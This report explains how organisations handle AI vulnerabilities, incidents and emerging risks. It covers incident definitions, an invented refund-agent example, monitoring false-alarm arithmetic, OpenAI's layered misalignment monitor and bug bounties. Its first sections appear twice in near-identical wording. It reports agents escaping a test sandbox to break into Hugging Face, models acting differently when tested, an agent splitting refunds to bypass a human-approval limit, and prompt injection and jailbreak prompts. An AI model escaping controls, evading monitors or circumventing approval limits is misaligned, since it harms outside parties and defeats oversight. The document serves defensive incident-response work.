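# Handling AI vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks: how test results feed into the response

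## What vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks are, and what has to be done about them

Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to find flaws in them, respond when something goes wrong, and decide what they must do when a test result is worrying. Software companies have done similar work for decades, calling it vulnerability management and incident response. The work is newer for AI and its terms are still unsettled, but AI is already contributing to losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI systems.

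A developer builds a model, the trained program that produces text or actions. A deployer uses the model in a product or process. Outside evaluators test models and products that they neither built nor run. Much of the newer difficulty comes from agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by using tools, for example to run code or use websites.

### The terms, and a refund agent to try them on

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which the OECD published in May 2024, bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may affect people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and the laws that protect them, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property.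 A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which could have become incidents but did not.

An organisation needs definitions of vulnerability and emerging risk, which Perset and Aranda do not give. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its safeguards or the surrounding system that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a filter or an access limit. An emerging risk is a harm that has not yet occurred, or not at scale, but that new capabilities, new uses or a trend in test results make more likely.

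In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $100 without a person's approval. The agent often approves claims for lost parcels without checking the courier's record, which is a vulnerability even before any customer notices it. Opening the agent to the public in this state creates a hazard. The shop has a near miss when the agent approves an $80 refund for a parcel that the courier did deliver, but a clerk cancels the payment before the money leaves. Customers then learn of the flaw and file 2,000 false claims over a weekend. The agent pays 600 of them and the shop loses $48,000, which is an incident. The emerging risk is that shoppers have begun to use their own agents, and one person with such an agent could file thousands of claims in a night, though nobody has yet done this to the shop.

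Definitions of an incident vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents, so a shop using its definition would report the refund that the clerk cancelled as an incident, while one using the OECD's would file it as a hazard. Counts of "AI incidents" from two organisations therefore mean little unless the reader knows which definition each used. Sorting is rough even with a fixed definition. The monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects cases from the news and uses language models to label each event and each article about it. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

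In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a term for incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits on its own. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the agencies' word for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and thereby breaks limits that its operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge of the agent. The incident may or may not affect an outside party.

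A control incident does not require harm, which is central to the OECD's definition of an incident. Suppose the shop owes a customer $240 and a person would need a day to approve the sum. The agent issues three refunds of $80 instead. The customer got what the shop owed, so it is hard to call this an incident under the OECD's definition. But the agent bypassed the $100 limit, which existed solely to bring in a person, and that looks like a control incident if the action counts as "significant". If a monitor had blocked the second payment, the shop would have had a control near-miss. The classification would also change if a customer had hidden an instruction to split the refund in an uploaded receipt, an attack known as prompt injection. The agencies treat actions that result from such an attack as instructed, so the shop would primarily have a security breach to deal with, rather than a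 control incident.

Combining the two sources gives a broad working definition of an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm or broke a limit set on the system. Laws that require companies to report incidents define them more narrowly.

### The tasks, and who does them

The work consists of seven tasks: find, judge, decide, fix, respond, notify and learn. They don't always happen in this order. In a live incident, an organisation has to respond first and may find the underlying flaw only afterwards. The US agencies arrange their ten recommended practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. For the refund agent, a sensible division of labour would be roughly as follows.

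| Task | Developer of the model | Deployer (the shop) | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Tests the model before release and monitors its use | Tests the agent against its own refund rules and reads the logs | Tests independently and reports flaws |
| Judge | Estimates how many customers' products share the flaw | Works out what the flaw could cost this shop | States how firmly the results support the finding |
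| Decide | Releases, restricts or delays the model | Launches, limits or switches off the agent | Advises, but does not decide |
| Fix | Retrains the model or adds filters | Narrows the agent's permissions and enforces limits in the payment system | Repeats the test on the repaired version |
| Respond | Helps to trace the cause and blocks abuse of the model | Stops the agent, keeps the logs, recovers the money | Investigates, if asked |
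| Notify | Warns other deployers, authorities and fellow developers | Tells customers, the developer and authorities | Reports privately first and publishes after an agreed time |
| Learn | Keeps the failed test and reruns it on later models | Changes its launch checks | Improves its tests |

A test result shows why the shop and the developer need each other. Suppose the shop's testers submit 200 false claims before launch and the agent pays 60 of them, or 30%. At $80 a refund, each false claim costs the shop $24 on average. With ten false claims a day, the expected loss is $240 a day, which the shop might accept. With 2,000 over a weekend, it is $48,000. The loss is larger because more people try, even though the agent pays the same percentage of claims. The shop is far better placed to estimate how many will try than the developer, who may never see its refund rules. But the developer can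 retrain the model, which the shop usually cannot do.

If the shop launches anyway, a named person should also be responsible for accepting or refusing the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards. It helps to set a threshold in advance, meaning a test result or capability level that obliges the organisation to take a stated action. An example is "No launch if the agent pays more than 2% of false claims". A statement like "We take test results seriously" is too vague to be a threshold, because a manager with a launch date can easily claim to have met it.

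### Why software practice transfers only in part

Much of established security practice also applies to AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA build their advice on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and its guide to incident response, and old rules such as giving a program only the access it needs apply unchanged to the refund agent. But the agencies also point to two properties of agents that go beyond established practice. Agents can act on their own, and they are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

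Nondeterminism makes bugs harder to reproduce, which is a routine step in software repair. The same false claim, word for word, may fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. A clean test is therefore weaker evidence that a flaw is absent than it would be for ordinary software. If a flaw appears in one run out of a hundred, independently each time, the probability that a hundred runs will all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A shop that handles 5,000 such claims a day would encounter the flaw about 50 times a day.

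A programmer can usually repair a bug in ordinary code by finding the lines at fault and changing them. A model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and no single line holds the rule "believe the customer". The developer can retrain the model, but retraining may disturb behaviour that was fine before, so teams keep regression tests, which they rerun on every later version to check that a fixed problem has not returned. In the refund case, the better repair is probably outside the model. The payment system is ordinary software, so a programmer can make it block a refund whenever the courier's record shows a delivery, however persuasive the customer is.

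Many products run on the same model, so an input that defeats the model's safeguards in one product may also defeat them in the others. It may even work on models from other developers, since developers train on overlapping material by similar methods. Security teams know this problem from shared software components, but there one supplier can issue one patch. When an attack works on several developers' models, each developer has to find its own remedy, and whoever discovered the attack has to consider whom to tell and in what order.

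The difference with the widest consequences, I think most people in security would agree, is that an AI incident need not have an attacker.

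## What vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks are, and what has to be done about them

Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to find the flaws in them, respond when something goes wrong, and decide what they must do about a worrying test result. Software companies have done comparable work for decades, calling it vulnerability management and incident response. The AI version is newer and its vocabulary is still unsettled, but AI systems are already contributing to losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million financial scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI systems.

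A developer builds a model, the trained program that produces text or actions. A deployer uses the model in a product or process. Outside evaluators test models and products that they neither built nor run. Much of the newer difficulty comes from agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code or using websites.

### The terms, and a refund agent to try them on

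In May 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and the laws that protect them, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which could have become incidents but did not.

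Perset and Aranda don't define "vulnerability" or "emerging risk", but an organisation needs both terms. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its safeguards or the surrounding system that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a filter or an access limit. An emerging risk is a harm that has not yet occurred, or not at scale, but that new capabilities, new uses or a trend in test results make more likely.

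In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $100 without a person's approval. The agent often approves claims for lost parcels without checking the courier's record. This is a vulnerability, even before any customer notices it. Opening the agent to the public in this state creates a hazard. One morning the agent approves an $80 refund for a parcel that the courier did deliver, but a clerk cancels the payment before the money leaves. This is a near miss. After word spreads, customers file 2,000 false claims over a weekend. The agent pays 600 of them and the shop loses $48,000, which is an incident. The emerging risk is that a single shopper could use an agent to file thousands of claims in a night. Shoppers have begun to use their own agents, but nobody has yet done this to the shop.

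Definitions of an AI incident differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses, so a shop that followed it would count the refund that the clerk cancelled as an incident, whereas under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard. Totals of "AI incidents" from two organisations therefore mean little unless the reader knows which definition each used. Even with a fixed definition, the sorting is rough. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a database built from news reports, in which language models label each event and each article about it. The event then takes the most common label among its articles, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

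In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined the term "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. SI stands for super intelligence, the agencies' word for AI. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby breaks limits that its operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge of the agent.

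The agencies' definition of a control incident does not require harm, which is central to the OECD's definition of an incident. Suppose the shop owes a customer $240 and a person would need a day to approve the refund. The agent issues three $80 refunds instead. The customer got what the shop owed, so this is hard to classify as an OECD incident. But the agent bypassed the $100 limit, which existed only to require a person's approval, so it looks like a control incident if one considers the action "significant". The agencies leave severity scores to future work. If a monitor had blocked the second payment, this would have been a control near-miss.

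The origin of the action matters too. A customer might have uploaded a receipt containing a hidden instruction to split the refund, an attack called prompt injection. The agencies treat actions that result from such an attack as instructed, so the shop would primarily be dealing with a security breach rather than a control incident.

Together, the two sources give a usable, broad definition of an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm or broke a limit set on the system. Laws that require companies to report incidents define them more narrowly.

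### The tasks, and who does them

The work consists of seven tasks: find, judge, decide, fix, respond, notify and learn. Their order can vary. In a live incident, an organisation has to respond immediately and may discover the underlying flaw only afterwards. The US agencies arrange their ten recommended practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. A sensible division of labour for the refund agent would be roughly as follows.

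| Task | Developer of the model | Deployer (the shop) | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Tests the model before release and monitors its use | Tests the agent against its own refund rules and reads the logs | Tests independently and reports flaws |
| Judge | Estimates how many customers' products share the flaw | Works out what the flaw could cost this shop | States how firmly the results support the finding |
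| Decide | Releases, restricts or delays the model | Launches, limits or switches off the agent | Advises, but does not decide |
| Fix | Retrains the model or adds filters | Narrows the agent's permissions and enforces limits in the payment system | Repeats the test on the repaired version |
| Respond | Helps to trace the cause and blocks abuse of the model | Stops the agent, keeps the logs, recovers the money | Investigates on request |
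| Notify | Warns other deployers, authorities and fellow developers | Tells customers, the developer and authorities | Reports privately first and publishes after an agreed time |
| Learn | Keeps the failed test and reruns it on later models | Changes its launch checks | Improves its tests |

A single test result shows why the shop and the developer need each other. Suppose the shop's testers submit 200 false claims before launch and the agent pays 60 of them, or 30%. At $80 a refund, each false claim costs the shop $24 on average. With ten false claims a day, the expected loss is $240 a day, which the shop might accept. With 2,000 over a weekend, it is $48,000. The loss grows with the number of people who try, even though the agent still pays 30% of false claims. The shop can estimate that number far better than the developer, who may never see its refund rules. But the developer can retrain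 the model, which the shop usually cannot do.

Launching the shop anyway would leave a residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, and a named person should also be responsible for accepting or refusing it. It helps to set a threshold beforehand, which is a test result or capability level that obliges the organisation to take a stated action. An example is "No launch if the agent pays more than 2% of false claims." A promise to "take test results seriously" is too vague to be a threshold, because a manager with a launch date could easily claim to have kept it.

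### Why software practice transfers only in part

Much of established cybersecurity practice transfers to AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA build their advice on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and its guide to incident response, and the old rule of giving a program only the access it needs applies unchanged to the refund agent. But the agencies also point to two properties of agents that go beyond established practice. Agents can act on their own, and they are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

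Nondeterminism makes it harder to reproduce a bug, which is a routine step in repairing software. The same false claim, word for word, may fail against an AI system on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. A clean test therefore shows less than it would for ordinary software. If a flaw appears in one run out of a hundred, independently each time, the chance that a hundred runs will all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A shop that handles 5,000 such claims a day would encounter the flaw about 50 times a day.

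A fault in a model is also harder to repair than a bug in ordinary code, where a programmer can usually find the lines at fault and change them. A model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and no single line holds the rule "believe the customer". The developer can retrain the model, but this may disturb behaviour that was fine before. Teams therefore keep regression tests, which they rerun on every later version to check that a fixed problem has not returned. In the refund case, the better repair is probably outside the model. The payment system is ordinary software, and it can refuse a refund when the courier's record shows a delivery, however persuasive the customer is.

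Many products run on the same model, so an input that defeats the model's safeguards in one product may defeat them in the others. It may also work on other developers' models, since developers train on overlapping material by similar methods. A flaw in a shared software component can likewise affect many products, but the component's supplier can issue a single patch. When an attack works on several developers' models, each developer has to find its own fix, and whoever discovered the attack has to decide whom to tell and in what order.

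Finally, an AI incident can happen without an attacker, and this probably changes the response work most. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposes two categories. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for instance by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the AI system is the source of the harm, through misuse or malfunction. The slides' examples of malfunction include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. A response team that starts by looking for an intruder in such cases will not find one. NIST planned to update existing cybersecurity practice for the attacks and to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

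### What companies say they do

Governments have begun asking companies these questions directly. In May 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD turned the code into a 39-question survey and opened it in February 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), an assessment by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Organisations take part voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

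Question 2b in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" Question 2h covers what the organisation does about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, including after deployment.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers both questions in full. Under 2b, OpenAI says it evaluates models before release and uses the findings to design controls, tune the model and decide whether to release it. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, often leads to changed instructions, retraining or new safeguards in the product. Under 2h, OpenAI describes a register in which each risk has an accountable owner until it is resolved. These answers touch on most of the seven tasks, but they give no threshold,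 deadline for a fix or example of a test result that changed a release. The closest thing to a binding rule appears under a different question, where OpenAI explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development.

Anthropic (2025) answered each question with one sentence that refers the reader to the Transparency Hub on its website. The answer to 2b cites the hub's section on risk assessments, and the answer to 2h cites the section on post-deployment monitoring. The hub may well hold more detail than OpenAI's paragraphs, but Anthropic can revise it at any time, so a later reader cannot be sure what the answer was in April 2025.

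Other companies' submissions varied just as much. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages from Microsoft, 30 from OpenAI, 28 from Google and 10 from Anthropic. Canada's TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable, saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

In September 2025 the OECD analysed the first 20 submissions and reported that many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (OECD, 2025). Larger developers tend to have more advanced systems for assessing society-wide risks, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and pass information to clients in contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). These findings rest on what the companies wrote about themselves. The OECD's staff check that an organisation is in an eligible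 country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but under the OECD's own rules they do not assess or verify the substance. The OECD may delist an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but it would depend on others to discover the mismatch.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 submissions, gathered 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found that most answers were high-level and difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan to do, and those that described red-teaming rarely gave figures such as error rates. These problems arose partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invited a yes with superficial detail. The assessment recommends more pointed sub-questions, including who has the authority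 to decide in high-risk situations and how a problem reaches that person. Readers need this missing information to learn what a bad test result obliges a company to do.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, with a simpler structure, separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers, and changes to account for AI agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The OECD's public list shows 31 reports dated 2 October 2026, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. The separate tracks meet one of the Brookings criticisms, since a shop that uses a refund agent no longer has to work out how to answer questions meant for the company that trained the model. The OECD still publishes submissions without reviewing them.

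## Finding problems: tests, monitoring and reports from outside

No single method finds every problem an organisation needs to act on, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff reviewed it and let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside testing organisations found further incidents at the end of July. OpenAI found others in August by searching its old logs, and in September independent researchers were still finding traces of its agents on public websites.

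The table compares the six main channels. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Channel | What it catches | What it tends to miss | Speed | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Flaws that testers thought to look for | Rare failures and behaviour that appears only in real use | Days to weeks | Model version, settings, every input and output |
| Outside evaluators | The in-house team's blind spots | Anything beyond the access they have | Weeks | Scope, access, findings, the developer's reply |
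| Monitoring in training and use | Known kinds of bad behaviour, at scale | New kinds, and anything the logs leave out | Minutes to hours | The alert, the session, who reviewed it and what they decided |
| User complaints | Harm that nobody thought to measure | Errors that benefit the user or that the user cannot see | Days to months | The complaint, linked to the session and model version |
| Researchers' reports | Flaws that take skill and patience to find | Products that researchers may not legally test | Unpredictable | Date received, steps to reproduce, replies |
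| Searches of old logs | What the live channels missed | Whatever nobody logged or somebody deleted | Weeks to months | Search criteria, dates covered, share that people read |

### Tests, and who runs them

The great advantage of testing before release is that failures do little harm. The refund agent can pay 60 false claims in a test without the shop losing any money. But the testers can only submit the claims they think of, while a real customer might send a photograph of somebody else's doorstep or argue for 40 messages. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use. It adds that some models have recognised when they were being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. Testers should also save the attempts that went well, because nobody can calculate a failure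 rate from the failures alone.

Outside evaluators bring different ideas and have no launch date to meet, but their findings depend heavily on what they can access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded relied largely on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product is similarly limited.

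OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms on disputes and publication probably matter most, because assessors working inside a company depend on it for access.

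Testing can also cause an incident, so testers need their own monitoring. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its evaluations of OpenAI models. It stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. The next day Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for OpenAI, reported that models had reached the public internet during a test. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

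### Watching a system in use

In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-4, a paper Rao and colleagues wrote for it. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They define monitoring as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation, and divide it into six categories. In the table below, the gaps come from their paper and the refund examples are invented.

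| Category | NIST's question | What the shop might watch | A gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Refunds that contradict the courier's record | No agreed baselines, and few reliable answers to check against |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Failed calls to the payment system | Logs scattered across many systems |
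| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Customers who ask for a person | Little research on how users and system change each other |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in uploaded receipts | Systems that act differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Refusals that break consumer law | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
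| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Honest customers refused more often in some districts | Harm spread so thinly that no single record reveals it |

Other gaps affect every category. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. They were also unsure what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. Some asked for "deviation thresholds", meaning departures from a baseline that would trigger a review or a correction. For instance, if the refund agent normally approves 70% of lost-parcel claims, the shop could require a person to investigate any day the agent approves more than 80%.

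Monitoring also costs money, especially for long agent tasks. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report what they find. Detailed logs create a privacy problem, because timestamps and a list of an agent's activities may be enough to identify the user.

The paper lists what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how often monitors fail. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshops, where participants talked relatively more about human factors. Perhaps people who run these systems find it harder to understand users than attackers.

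Ordinary security tools do not fill these gaps. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that network, device and identity monitoring may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as records that help investigators. A log with only the customer's message and the agent's reply would show that the agent paid $80, but not that it never looked up the courier's record.

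### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor checks 10 million sessions a day, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful sessions, so it raises 90 true alerts and misses 10 sessions. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, which adds about 10,000 false alerts. The team therefore receives about 10,090 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them involve a harmful session.

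Let *p* be the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

which comes to 0.000009 / 0.00100899 in this case, or about 0.9%. If a person needs three minutes per alert, the day's alerts take about 505 hours, the work of 63 people on eight-hour shifts. They would dismiss about 111 false alerts for every real one, and after a week of this they might well dismiss a real one too.

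A second stage of review can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose an AI reviewer reads each flagged session in full and passes on 95% of the real alerts but only 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real alerts and 200 false ones for people to check, so 30% are real, and two people can check them all in a day. However, the reviewer wrongly dismisses four or five harmful sessions, in addition to the ten that the monitor missed.

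The initial screen can be more sensitive when later stages remove false alarms. The table adds a design in which the screen catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Flagged sessions go to the same reviewer and then to an investigator, which passes on 95% of real alerts and 5% of false ones.

| Design | Real alerts that reach people | False alerts that reach people | Share real | Harmful sessions lost |
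|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Original screen and reviewer | 86 | 200 | 30% | 14 |
| Sensitive screen, reviewer and investigator | 89 | 100 | 47% | 11 |

The three-stage design misses only slightly more harmful sessions than the original screen alone, and leaves people only about 190 alerts to read. But the AI reviewer must now read 100,000 sessions a day, ten times as many as before.

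These gains depend on the reviewer's error rate for sessions that the screen has already flagged, which tend to be the confusing ones. If the screen and the reviewer make the same mistakes, the reviewer might let through 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%. People would then get 2,000 false alerts along with the 86 real ones, and only 4% of the alerts would be real.

The result also depends on how common the harm is. In a risky training environment where 1 session in 100 is harmful, about 90% of the original screen's flags would be correct, even without further checks. A vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" therefore means little to a buyer who does not know how rare the harm is in their own product.

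### How OpenAI arranges the stages

OpenAI now uses a system of this kind for its own agents and described it in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). Small classifiers screen patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them so that they miss little. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events. An automated investigation and a human response come last.

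According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced training runs and staff use of its coding agent, Codex, skip the initial screen and go straight to the AI reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the screen for further review. This is sensible because a team that reads only alerts never learns what its screen misses. In the worked example, a 5% sample would be about 500,000 sessions a day and would include one of the missed harmful sessions every two days on average, which is enough to reveal a gap in the screen within weeks. But a reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions would produce another 10,000 false alerts a day from the sample alone, which the later stages would also have to filter.

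Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two detection times. OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original incident, the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it expanded the system. The second detection is better evidence because it was live. In September, a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

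Fast detection did not lead to an equally fast stop. The September run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. On 27 June, a person looked at the alert, but the evaluation continued. Teams should measure the time from alert to decision and from decision to action, and record what the reviewer could see when deciding.

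### Taking in reports from outside

Users notice things that no monitor measures, but they report selectively. A customer the refund agent wrongly refuses will probably complain, while one who receives $80 the shop does not owe will keep quiet. Participants in the NIST workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others never report because the process is too much trouble or they do not know it exists.

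A channel that brings in few reports can still be worth running. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff contributed only 7% of reports, but also added information to another 7% that came from other sources.

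Security companies have long had procedures for handling reports from independent researchers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies lag far behind and proposed three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form to report AI flaws, companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to every organisation affected. The shared infrastructure is aimed at jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) that work on several companies' models. Rao and colleagues quote the paper's point that no central body exists to receive such reports. Some practitioners are unsure even which kinds of problem to report where, and one asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

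The refund shop could solve that problem with a single contact address for both, since an outsider often cannot tell which kind of flaw they have found. The rest of its policy could fit on a page. Researchers may test the agent with their own accounts and orders, must not read other customers' data, and must stop once they have shown that the flaw exists. The shop replies within two working days, gives a first assessment within ten, and sends an update every two weeks until it closes the case. Meeting a deadline for the first reply takes little work, and a researcher who hears nothing for a month may well publish the flaw.

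The policy should also include a safe harbour. Researchers who test a live product may break its terms of use and sometimes the law on computer misuse. In a safe-harbour clause, the company promises not to sue them, report them to the police or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow the published rules. The promise does not bind prosecutors, and the shop cannot give anyone permission to attack the courier's systems.

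### What bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw privately. OpenAI has separate programmes for security flaws, other safety problems and biological risks. In November 2026 it sharply raised the security rewards, bringing the maximum to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI had previously raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000.

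The maximum reward has risen to $171,925 entirely through bonuses, and the base reward for an exceptional flaw is still up to $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature, another of 1.15 for a high-quality report, and a third multiplier for researchers with a long record in the programme. The maximum implies that the third is also 1.15, since $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

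Higher base rewards for less exceptional flaws will probably affect more researchers. A critical flaw in ChatGPT or Codex can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 with the same three multipliers. OpenAI also applies the new scale to reports awaiting payment and tops up rewards from the previous 30 days. Punto Informatico considered the old rewards low compared with competitors' and mentioned a security team that received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

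Higher rewards attract more bad reports as well as good ones. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, an open-source project, ended their bounty after receiving large numbers of unreliable reports, many written with AI. Sorting these reports raises the same problem as other false alarms, but a person usually has to do the first reading. OpenAI's 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration should help, because it pays the sender to do part of the checking.

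The other two programmes cover flaws that a security bounty would normally exclude. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The biology programme is private and began with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which offered $25,000 to the first vetted applicant who found a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

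The original biology bounty put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable for material that might help someone make a biological weapon. But if the same prompt works on another company's model, the researcher cannot warn that company and must rely on OpenAI to do so. Longpre and colleagues wanted shared infrastructure to prevent this. An agreement could preserve secrecy while still allowing confidential reports to other affected developers.

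### Searching the old logs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases in which its models had acted on outside systems in ways nobody had requested. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data. AI flags material and people examine it, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. People could not do this alone, because even if only one millionth of the data were text worth reading, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 60 years without a break.

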